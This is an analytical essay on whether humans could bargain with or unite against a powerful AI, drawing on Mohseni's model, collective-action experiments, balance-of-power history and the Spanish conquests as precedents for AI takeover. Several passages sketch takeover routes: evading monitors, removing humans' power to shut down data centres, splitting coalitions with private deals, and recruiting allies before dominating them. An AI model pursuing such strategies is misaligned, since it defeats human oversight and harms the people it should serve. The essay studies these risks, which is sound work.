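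Competition among AIs could still help humans in a way the model leaves out. Humans might find it easier to play divided AIs off against one another, as Hume thought women did with men. But competition could also hurt humans, since it gives AIs more reason to grab resources before their rivals do. In Mohseni's model of selection, which bears on this risk, some AIs leave humans a share, others keep everything, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The greedy kind spreads unless its expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give away.

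Suppose that share is 0.1, monitors catch half of the greedy AIs, and each one caught loses 30 percent of its resources. The expected penalty is 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so the greedy AIs die out. If monitors catch only a fifth of them, the penalty falls to 0.06 and the greedy AIs take over the population. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as the greedy kind spreads. In this example, the greedy kind would then take over once it made up more than a third of the population.

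### An AI with no reason to do harm

In a 2024 argument that Mohseni discusses, Matthew Barnett says that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who care only about their own consumption takes few resources, so an AI with limited wants could let them consume what they want. Gorillas in a forest that nobody wants to farm are in a similar position.

Mohseni accepts much of this argument. If the AI can get what it wants without touching anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and can live as they did before AI, though the mutual benefit ends. They end up worse off only if the AI wants something of theirs. That could happen without a war, since an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

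He also argues that people may care about more than consumption. Suppose they put half the weight in their own welfare on being able to correct the AI, and would use full control to override it half of the time. If the AI's goal were fully satisfied at the agreed split, it would accept this control only if α were at least 0.5, however limited the goal was. If people overrode it only a tenth of the time, an α of about 0.17 would be enough. The more effective the oversight, the more an AI has to care to accept it. Barnett's reply therefore works better for people content with a comfortable reserve than for people who want to stay in charge.

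### Modest and unlimited goals

Barnett's argument is strongest if AI has goals that it can satisfy with limited resources. In Mohseni's model, near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with its value to humans. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In the 294 where the AI was highly independent, a strong bargainer and able to do people a lot of harm, the median weight it needed to put on human welfare was 0.984 if its goals were insatiable and 0.511 if the value of its goals didn't rise with capability. The assumption evidently makes a large difference, although the results aren't probabilities, because he chose the ranges himself.

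The assumption has some support, since almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Yudkowsky adds that companies want AI that works tenaciously on hard problems, so they would replace one that settled for a single solar panel in the woods. An AI with modest aims might also build a more ambitious one to pursue them. These arguments give reason to expect that some AI systems will seek vast resources, but they don't show that every powerful AI's demand for resources will grow faster than the burden of looking after people shrinks.

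If people needed only one part in 2.2 billion of the resources, as in the sunlight example, Mohseni's formula would require an AI with a capability of 1,000 to give them a weight of only about one in 800,000. Mohseni doesn't make this calculation, and the figure depends on the units, as before. An AI would have to be hundreds of millions of times more capable than his starting point before the formula required it to care about people even half as much as it cared about everything else. Yudkowsky would probably answer that developers don't know how to give an AI even a little of the right kind of care. He may be right, but that is a claim about training, which arguments about bargaining can't settle.

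### What the result rests on

The core of Mohseni's argument is nearly true by definition: an AI that cares nothing for people, doesn't need them and can't be hurt by them loses by leaving them anything. His model makes this precise and shows how much leverage people would need. It doesn't show that the world is heading towards that situation. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that growing capability makes AI more independent, better at bargaining, more dangerous to people if talks fail and harder for people to hurt.

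Growing independence seems the most plausible of these, since developers are working on AI that could do people's jobs and robots that could maintain its hardware. But Mohseni allows that new kinds of human work could keep appearing. He recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people, as well as how capable the systems are.

The assumption that people will find it harder to hurt a more capable AI is less secure. It holds if the damage they can do stays fixed while the AI's output grows. But if they could shut off the power to 30 percent of its data centres however many it built, γ would stay at 0.3. The AI would have every reason to remove that ability, and a much smarter AI might find a way to do it.

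Most of the model treats humans as a single party, which favors them. When Mohseni lets several identical groups supply the same thing to an AI, they undercut each other until the winner gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. In another example, 5 percent of people control the chips and other supplies that the AI depends on. This group stays above its old living standard, without any care from the AI, until θ reaches 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on their welfare even when θ is only 0.5. That gap comes from his assumption that the majority bargains less well and has more to lose from conflict. The undercutting doesn't depend on that assumption, and suppliers could prevent it by agreeing on a price if they all kept to it.

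## Why groups often fail to unite against a common threat

A collective-action problem can stop people from resisting a danger that they all recognise. In such a problem, all members of a group gain if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. For example, suppliers who agree on a price for the chips an AI needs would all gain by keeping to it, but each would gain more by secretly charging less while the others kept to it.

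### Cheating and mistrust

Suppose two kingdoms, A and B, face the same invader. Raising an army costs a kingdom 3, and each army benefits both kingdoms by 2 because it helps keep the invader out of the whole region. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B raises an army | B stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **A raises an army** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A stays idle** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the two-player case, known as the prisoners' dilemma, A and B each choose whether to raise an army against a common threat. If B raises an army, A gets 1 by raising one too and 2 by staying idle. If B stays idle, A loses 1 by raising an army alone and gets 0 by staying idle. A therefore does better by staying idle whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both stay idle and get 0, when each could have had 1 if both had raised armies.

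Now suppose the invader can beat either army alone but not both together, and that stopping it is worth 4 to each kingdom.

| | B raises an army | B stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **A raises an army** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A stays idle** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it is sure the other will. A no longer gains by letting B fight alone, but it loses 3 if it arms and B doesn't, so it should arm only if it thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to do so. Larger coalitions require more trust. If ten kingdoms all had to arm, with the same payoffs, each would need to be about 97 percent reliable, because the chance that the other nine all arm would then be 0.97⁹, or about 76 percent. A large coalition can therefore collapse even if everyone wants it to succeed and nearly everyone is dependable.

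The two problems have different remedies. In the collective-action problem, a fine of more than 1 for staying idle would make arming the better choice whatever the neighbour did, but independent kingdoms have no common ruler to collect it. Trust doesn't help, since a kingdom that is certain its neighbour will arm gains by staying at home. In the assurance game, the kingdoms only need good reason to believe each other, which they could get by letting observers watch the troops assemble.

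### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six students paid towards a shared target. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten at 50 percent, and none of ten at 10 percent.

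Some of these failures were sensible. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €36 on average at the 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and only €4 at 90 percent. Half the groups still missed the target at 90 percent, which is surprising because success was worth five times as much as giving up.

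That failure rate varies between experiments. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran the 90 percent version with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups whose players started with equal amounts of money succeeded. So did all 26 groups whose players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60, although the poorest players paid about 71 percent of their money and the richest about 47 percent. The visitors paid more than their fair share early on, whereas Milinski's students fell behind, and the groups that succeeded had to catch up in the last rounds. It isn't clear why the visitors did so much better.

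### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

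When the threshold was known to be 150 chips and the loss was known to be €15, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When only the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when only the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, just one of the ten groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7 percent. When both were uncertain, three of the ten groups had a chance, of 20 percent at most. A spinning wheel then set the threshold, and all four groups that had a chance lost.

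The difference arises because uncertainty about the threshold changes the incentives, turning an assurance game back into a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips. A player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €1 and loses €15. Now suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 and the group is on course to buy 200, which would make it safe. Buying one chip fewer saves a player €1 and adds only 1 percentage point to the risk of losing €15, which costs 15 cents on average. The player also gives up the 5 cents the chip would have paid, but still comes out 80 cents ahead, while the group as a whole loses €2.

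Not knowing the threshold also changed how the students talked. When the threshold was known, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, the average proposal rose from about 150 chips to about 166, but the groups bought fewer than 80 on average. Students told the researchers they used their proposals to get others to contribute.

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, withholding an expensive chip costs a player 15/*R* + 0.05 euros on average and saves 1 euro, so players gain by withholding once *R* is above about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups for each.

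| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down at almost exactly the point the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

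Later experiments found a weaker effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a ten-round game like Milinski's with 240 people in Australia. When the target was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 percent of groups raised $120. But average payments fell only from $119 to about $101, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students had cut theirs in half. Some groups learned midway that the target was between $108 and $132, and 70 percent of those groups raised $120. Each version had only ten groups, so that improvement could be due to chance.

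The same researchers then ran a larger study with 750 players, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the target averaged half of everyone's money, uncertainty about its exact size did not significantly change what groups paid, but when it averaged three-quarters, uncertainty significantly lowered payments. An unknown threshold seems to make people contribute less only when safety is expensive.

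Making people more afraid may not make them much more cooperative. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) found that the threat of severe adverse events did not affect cooperation in public goods games. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, did find that shared risk promotes cooperation. But Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared players before and after Covid-19 and found that the pandemic had made little difference to how much they contributed.

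### What students playing for small sums can show

These experiments isolate causes well. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what the players knew about the threshold, and cooperation collapsed among people who understood the game and would all have gained from success. The experiments can't show how often governments would fail, because the success rate varies widely with the setting, as the results from the Barcelona fair show.

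*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 sources. Of the studies it covers, 92 used only students, and only 17 let the players communicate. Most games ask people to pay into a fund, but governments facing a real danger often have to give up something profitable. Two of the studies also compared how people played with how much they gave to real climate projects, and found that behaviour in the games may be a poor guide to real donations.

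Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other and punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the ozone treaty's trade restrictions turned a collective-action problem into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. A common technical standard can have the same effect if it becomes more useful to each country as others adopt it. This happened with rules on oil discharges from tankers.

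The threat in these games is a spinning wheel, which is much simpler than a hostile AI that could offer one player a private deal or mislead the group about the threshold. Even without being misled, people may not know when an AI is about to become too strong to stop. The experiments suggest that such uncertainty would weaken cooperation most if the necessary precautions required large sacrifices.

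### Whether states unite against a would-be hegemon

States have faced this problem for thousands of years, with opponents who did make private deals. According to balance-of-power theory, hegemons (states strong enough to dominate all the others around them) should be rare, because states that want to survive will balance against a rising power by arming themselves or allying to stop it. The best-known modern version is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that a balance can form even if no state wants one, as long as states look after their own survival in a world without a government above them.

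Modern European history fits balance-of-power theory well. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each came close to dominating the continent, and coalitions defeated all three. If balancing is this reliable, there is good reason to expect humanity to unite against a powerful AI.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked beyond modern Europe. They made eight case studies covering more than two thousand years, including ancient China, India and the Near East, and found no general tendency towards balance. Hegemons often won. Three of the causes they give have to do with the threatened states:

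- Each state left the costly work of resistance to its neighbours.
- States weren't sure which of several rivals would turn out to be the most dangerous.
- Rulers were slow to copy a rival's successful methods, because reforms that would have strengthened the state threatened powerful people inside it.

Leaving the fight against a common enemy to others can end badly, as it did in ancient China. Seven large states competed there in the fourth and third centuries BC, and Qin, in the west, gradually became the strongest. Five of the others attacked it together in 318 BC and lost. Qin also broke up alliances with bribes and promises. According to Chinese histories, its envoy offered the state of Chu a large piece of land to abandon its ally Qi, then refused to hand it over. Later, Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five states one after another. No state was left to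 help Qi when it surrendered in 221 BC.

In the eastern Mediterranean, the main difficulty was knowing whom to fear. Around 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon, a neighbour that had been expanding at their expense. Rome defeated Macedon, and within about sixty years it dominated the Greek world. The request was understandable, since Macedon was close and Rome was far away, but it helped Rome against one of the few states that might have resisted it.

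Wohlforth and colleagues also argue that hegemons lasted longer when they had an administration that could turn captured land into taxes and soldiers. Without one, conquests only overstretched them. A balance of power was more likely to survive where new states could enter from outside, as Russia and later the United States did in Europe. If humanity as a whole were losing to an AI, no outside power could help it.

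Waltz defended balance-of-power theory by arguing that balances form again sooner or later, though the theory can't predict when. Every ancient empire did eventually fall, but Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries, and an eventual balance didn't help the states it had absorbed.

A better reply limits the claim to powers that seem threatening. Jack Levy and William Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), argue that Europe's great powers tended to ally against a dominant land power but not against the leading sea power, which threatened their territory less and offered them trade. Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive strength and apparent intentions as well as power. This would explain why no great alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt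 says the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody.

Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, argues in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. He thinks a weak version is still defensible, in which states face pressure to balance but a balance won't necessarily result.

The narrower versions fit the evidence better, but they are less reassuring about AI. If states unite mainly against a neighbour that openly threatens them, an AI that seemed friendly and sold useful services might become very powerful before anyone formed a coalition against it.

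### The alliance against Hitler

The alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union shows that bitter enemies can unite. Winston Churchill had pressed for military intervention against the Soviet government in 1919, and Soviet leaders regarded Britain as a leading capitalist enemy. In August 1939 Britain and France tried to negotiate an alliance with the Soviet Union. The talks stalled when the Soviets demanded the right to send troops through Poland, and the Poles refused because they feared the troops would never leave.

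Stalin made a pact with Hitler that month, and the two divided Poland in September. For almost two years the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain, and in early 1940 Britain and France drew up plans to bomb Soviet oilfields. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin of German preparations against him. Stalin's own spies warned him too, but he suspected Britain was trying to drag him into the war.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill promised help that evening. On 12 July Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to support each other and not to make a separate peace. The second promise addressed each side's fear that the other would make a deal with Hitler and leave it to fight alone, which is the main risk in an assurance game. The United States began sending the Soviet Union aid that autumn and entered the war in December.

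By then the war had lasted more than two years, and Germany had conquered Poland, Norway, France, Greece and several other countries. The partners still distrusted each other. Stalin complained for years that his allies were putting off an invasion of France, which came only in June 1944. But the alliance held until Germany surrendered, because each side needed the other's help to win.

Britain and the Soviet Union survived the late start partly because Britain was surrounded by sea and the Soviet Union had enough land and people to absorb enormous losses, including about 27 million deaths by the end of the war. People could not count on surviving a similar delay against an AI that was improving quickly.

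Hitler also did much to unite his enemies by attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting and then declaring war on the United States. A more patient opponent could have kept giving Stalin reasons to stay out of the war, as Qin did with Qi.

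## Indigenous allies in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

In August 1521 an army made up almost entirely of indigenous people from Mexico captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, for the king of Spain. Societies in Mexico and Peru had rulers who planned campaigns, sent ambassadors, enforced laws and raised huge armies, so their defeat tests the organisation objection better than the helplessness of apes does. These societies used their capacity to organise largely against one another.

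### How Tenochtitlan fell

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, which collected tribute from several million people. Its territory surrounded Tlaxcala, a smaller state that had resisted conquest for decades. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men and marched inland, defying the Spanish governor of Cuba.

In September the Tlaxcalans and their Otomi allies fought Cortés in several battles. They then offered him food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of warriors, as archaeologist David Carballo relates in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The Tlaxcalans later played down the fighting. An illustrated history that a Tlaxcalan chronicler took to the Spanish king shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys, but an Otomi map of the same events shows Spanish horsemen beheading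 people.

On the way to Tenochtitlan, Cortés and his new Tlaxcalan allies massacred the lords of Cholula. Cortés told his king that he had acted to stop a plot. The historian Matthew Restall thinks the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for recently leaving their alliance and joining the Aztecs. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a review of Restall's book of the same name, Cañizares-Esguerra adds that the Tlaxcalans had chosen the route.

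The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan in November. By Cortés's account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Restall argues that Moctezuma was in charge and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as additions to his collection. Cortés later left for the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and he recruited the survivors. When he got back, the city was in revolt. At the end of June 1520 the Spaniards fled at night with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala.

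Tlaxcala could probably have ended the invasion at this point. According to Spanish chroniclers, Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards. The general who had fought Cortés the year before wanted to accept, but the other lords refused.

Smallpox reached central Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés. It killed both Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had done most to bring about the alliance with Cortés. *Impacto militar de la caída de Tenochtitlan* (Brokmann, 2021) estimates that epidemics had halved the population by the time the siege began in May 1521.

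By then part of Texcoco's ruling family had changed sides too. Prince Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés and supplied warriors and a base on the lake. The best-known account of his part in the war, published in English by Penn State University Press, is by his great-great-grandson, so it may well exaggerate his importance.

Estimates of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan vary widely. Brokmann gives about 1,500 Spaniards and 200,000 to 300,000 indigenous warriors, which would make the army less than 1 percent Spanish. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives about 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and 80,000 allies, or between 1 and 2 percent Spanish. One Tlaxcalan ruler reportedly put the allies at only 20,000, but even then more than nine in ten of the attackers would have been indigenous.

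Many of Cortés's allies had been Aztec subjects until recently, and their loyalty to him depended on how the war was going. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) describes a battle in late June in which the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and then executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were starving, sick and in retreat, and the city surrendered on 13 August. As in an assurance game, each group was willing to fight if it expected enough of the others to fight too.

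### How the Inca empire fell

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through a civil war. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons, Huáscar in Cusco and Atahualpa in the north, fought over the throne from 1529 until Atahualpa won in 1532.

Francisco Pizarro arrived that year with 168 soldiers. In November he invited Atahualpa to meet him in the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he came into the square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards killed many of them and seized him. While a prisoner, Atahualpa had Huáscar killed. He paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him in July 1533.

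Conquistadors commonly looked for whoever was in charge. Ife explains in *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* that an early meeting with the ruler could bring a friendly reception "or a bloodless coup". The meeting at Cajamarca was very bloody, but it gave Pizarro a hostage whose orders people obeyed. Seizing one leader would have achieved much less in a country with many independent chiefs.

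Pizarro also found allies among peoples whom the Incas had conquered in the previous century. The Cañari had backed Huáscar against Atahualpa, who took revenge by destroying their main city and killing many of them. Their chief Vilchumlay made an alliance with Pizarro in 1532, before Cajamarca. The Chachapoya, who had repeatedly rebelled against the Incas, also supported the Spaniards. The Huanca of the central highlands supplied them with food, porters and soldiers. Even Huáscar's relatives in Cusco at first welcomed Pizarro as an ally against Atahualpa's generals, and one of them, Manco Inca, became emperor with Spanish backing.

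Spanish abuses soon turned Manco against his partners. In May 1536 he besieged Cusco with an army that most estimates put at 100,000 or more. About 190 Spaniards held the city, together with Cañari, Chachapoya and other indigenous fighters. Manco's forces destroyed four Spanish columns on their way to relieve it, and one of his generals attacked Lima, where indigenous allies again helped the Spaniards hold out. But many of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant, and in the spring of 1537 several hundred Spaniards returned from an expedition to Chile. Manco gave up the siege. His half-brother Paullu stayed with the Spaniards, and they later made him emperor in Cusco in Manco's place.

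Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains north-west of Cusco, and founded a state there. Spanish fugitives he had sheltered murdered him in the 1540s, but the state lasted until 35 years after his withdrawal. His sons carried out raids but also negotiated with the Spanish. One left Vilcabamba in return for estates near Cusco, and another signed a peace treaty in 1566. In 1572 a Spanish army with Cañari troops captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru, and a Cañari executioner beheaded him in Cusco.

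### Why the allies joined

Each of these peoples had a familiar and dangerous enemy nearby. Tlaxcala had spent decades resisting the Aztecs, and Atahualpa had recently slaughtered the Cañari. Joining a small band of foreigners to balance against the strongest power in the region made sense. A Cañari chief who turned Pizarro away might have been dead within a year, so he had more immediate concerns than what Spanish rule would do to his grandchildren.

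The allies could not have judged what Spanish rule would bring. It had already devastated the indigenous people of the Caribbean islands, but Tlaxcala had no way to learn this in any detail, and news of Mexico's fate had not reached the Andes in a form that anyone there could use. Carballo argues that the allies expected the usual Mexican arrangement, in which a city that won a war demanded tribute and left the loser's government, religion and economy alone. Spain was starting to build an empire that controlled all three directly. Brokmann finds that Spain's indigenous allies regarded themselves as the real winners in 1521 and expected to share out territory and tribute as usual.

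Any group that refused alone would also have taken a risk. If Tlaxcala had turned Cortés away in 1520 and he had found other partners, it might have had to face him later without having earned his gratitude. All these peoples would probably have been better off if none had joined the Spanish, but none could make the others refuse.

Matthew and Oudijk (2007), in *Indian conquistadors*, brought together studies of the allies as conquerors in their own right, whereas older histories often treated them as dupes or traitors. In a 2012 UNC Press Blog interview, *Laura E. Matthew on Indigenous conquistadors and complex identities in Guatemala*, Matthew says that the allies helped plan expeditions, raised troops and proposed alliances, often in pursuit of their own goals. One group from central Mexico painted its campaign in Guatemala on a wall-sized cloth, giving its own warriors the main roles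 and the Spaniards minor ones. Publishers Weekly's review of an earlier book by Restall, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives".

The allies' own records need the same caution as Cortés's letters, because many allies were asking the Crown for rewards and had reason to exaggerate what they had done. But both kinds of source record that the allies took part in huge numbers, and nothing suggests that Cortés could have forced them all to.

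The term "civil war" can also hide how the war ended. Immediately after the siege, Tlaxcala and Texcoco seemed likely to dominate the region, and the thousand or so Spaniards present were far from controlling Mexico. Spain gained control gradually over the next few decades, while it sent more people and epidemics killed most of the indigenous population. The allies faced a commitment problem, because nothing bound Cortés or his successors to the promises he made in 1520, when he needed allies.

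### What the allies received

Tlaxcala did better than most indigenous allies. Charles V gave it the title of city in 1535, and it kept its own indigenous government under the Crown. It also avoided permanent *encomienda*, the system under which a Spaniard received the tribute and labour of a community. In 1562 it sent an embassy to the king to ask for more privileges. Martínez Baracs (2024) argues in *Los franciscanos aliados del gobierno indio de Tlaxcala en el siglo XVI* that an alliance with Franciscan friars prevented political division, loss of land and too many Spanish estates. According to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, the Tlaxcalans continued for centuries to remind the Crown of their services.

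The privileges were impressive on paper, but many were purely honorary, and officials ignored others or soon stopped observing them. The most valuable, exemption from tribute, never took effect, and Tlaxcala paid tribute every year from 1521. Its survival as a community wasn't purely a reward for its alliance either. Lockhart points out in *Complex Municipalities* that indigenous states in central Mexico generally persisted through the sixteenth century, and many lasted until the end of Spanish rule. The Spanish found it convenient to govern through them, whichever side they had fought on.

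Nearby Huejotzingo also joined Cortés early. In 1560 its leaders sent the Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain*, asking for relief from a crushing increase in tribute. The indigenous conquerors who settled in Guatemala had self-government and a higher status than the local Maya, and they asked for rewards in the same legal form that Spanish conquistadors used.

In Peru the Huanca used quipus, knotted cords on which Andean officials stored numbers, to record what Spain owed them. In 1561 the lords of Hatun Xauxa, one of the Huanca divisions, had these records read out to a court in Lima. The records listed the llamas, maize, cloth and people the Huanca lords had provided since Pizarro's arrival, along with what Spaniards had simply taken. The son of one lord carried the family's case to Spain, and Philip II granted him a coat of arms.

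That was much less than Tlaxcala had won. Spaniards held the Huanca in *encomienda*, and from the 1570s the Huanca had to send labourers to the notoriously deadly mercury mines at Huancavelica. Tlaxcala's main privileges belonged to the whole community, whereas the best-documented rewards for the Huanca were honours for individual lords. Some Cañari and Chachapoya in Cusco did better, because they were exempt from tribute in return for serving as guards.

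Spain therefore kept its bargains with the allies partially and unevenly, mostly where they were still useful to it. It needed Cañari guards in a city full of Incas. It went on using Tlaxcalan soldiers in other wars, and in 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved to the northern frontier in exchange for new privileges. Divisions among the Spaniards also helped the allies, since kings worried about colonists becoming too powerful and friars competed with the colonists for influence. The allies used Spanish law skilfully to exploit those divisions, but the judges who heard their cases always worked for Spain, the other party to the bargains.

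### The conquests as precedents for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, uses these events in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to dispute the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquistadors started with a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about the region and quarrelled violently among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', but not by a huge margin.

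His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Like Cortés, he relied on local allies.

In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A newcomer wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight, so it never has to face everyone at once. He suggested that a conflict over AI could set people with AI advisers against people without them. The side with advisers might win and later find that the advisers were in charge.

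Kokotajlo begins his post by warning that he is not a historian, hadn't studied the cases in detail and couldn't prove anything about AI from them. After criticism, he added that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that qualification after reading three long history books and now stands by his original claim.

#### Disease

Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories in the Americas. He argued that an empire that has lost most of its people is barely an empire, so the lesson would be that an AI might use a pandemic. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that the first epidemics killed closer to 50 percent of the population than 90 percent. Even a 90 percent loss would only have cut the empires' numerical advantage from, say, 10,000 to one to 1,000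 to one.

Tlaxcala joined Cortés months before smallpox reached Mexico, which supports Kokotajlo's account of how Cortés got his allies. Barnett has a stronger case in Peru, where the epidemic probably caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease also helps explain why the allies couldn't hold Spain to its promises. Kokotajlo himself suggests, in a comment on another copy of the post, that disease may have let the Spaniards betray their allies after Tenochtitlan fell.

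#### Technology and reinforcement

Another commenter quotes a military historian who thinks horses, steel, ships and disciplined infantry gave almost any large Old World army an overwhelming advantage. If so, the conquests don't show that a modest lead is enough for conquest. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. The capture of 68 Spaniards in June 1521 supports his reply, although cavalry seems to have been devastating in open country.

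Kokotajlo is less convincing when he says that the conquerors succeeded more or less without support from home. Cortés landed with about 500 men and lost hundreds of Spaniards in 1520, yet he had at least about 1,000 for the siege of Tenochtitlan. At least half of them must have come later, including the men sent to arrest him. In Peru, Spaniards kept arriving throughout the 1530s. As Kokotajlo acknowledges, the conquistadors' claim to speak for a powerful king may also have made people more willing to listen to them. An AI acting alone would have no home country to send reinforcements or lend it authority, though it might be able to copy itself onto more computers.

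#### Dependence on local allies

If more than nine-tenths of the army was indigenous, it is misleading to say that a tiny force conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo partly accepts this, since recruiting allies is central to his argument. But Restall's account undermines Kokotajlo's view that the conquistadors won partly through superior cunning. If the Tlaxcalans chose the route and planned the massacre at Cholula, much of the strategy was theirs, and the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico without having outwitted their partners at the start. This is not reassuring about AI, because a newcomer may not need to be the best strategist in an alliance if it will later be the strongest member.

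#### Successful expeditions

Most stories about conquerors are about those who succeeded. When someone at the talk asked Kokotajlo about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he isn't picking two lucky wins from a long list of similar attempts.

But Spaniards failed against other kinds of society. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He spent three years marching and fighting through what is now the south-eastern United States, found no empire to seize and died by the Mississippi. Only about half of his men got out. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no central ruler, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed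 largely independent for about three centuries.

These failures suggest that conquest was easiest where an empire already collected tribute from resentful subjects, because the newcomers could recruit those subjects and then take over the tribute system. The failures make the conquests of Mexico and Peru look less typical, but they don't refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that such takeovers are sometimes possible.

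### What carries over to AI

The part of Kokotajlo's argument that holds up best is the arithmetic of how a small newcomer can come to dominate larger powers. Suppose an empire has 50 units of strength, its enemies have 45 and a newcomer has 10. The newcomer has less than a tenth of the total and would lose to either of the others alone, but whichever side it joins becomes the stronger one. Suppose it joins the empire's enemies and they win, but its allies lose 25 units while it gains 15 from home. The newcomer then has 25 units to its allies' 20 and can dictate terms to them.

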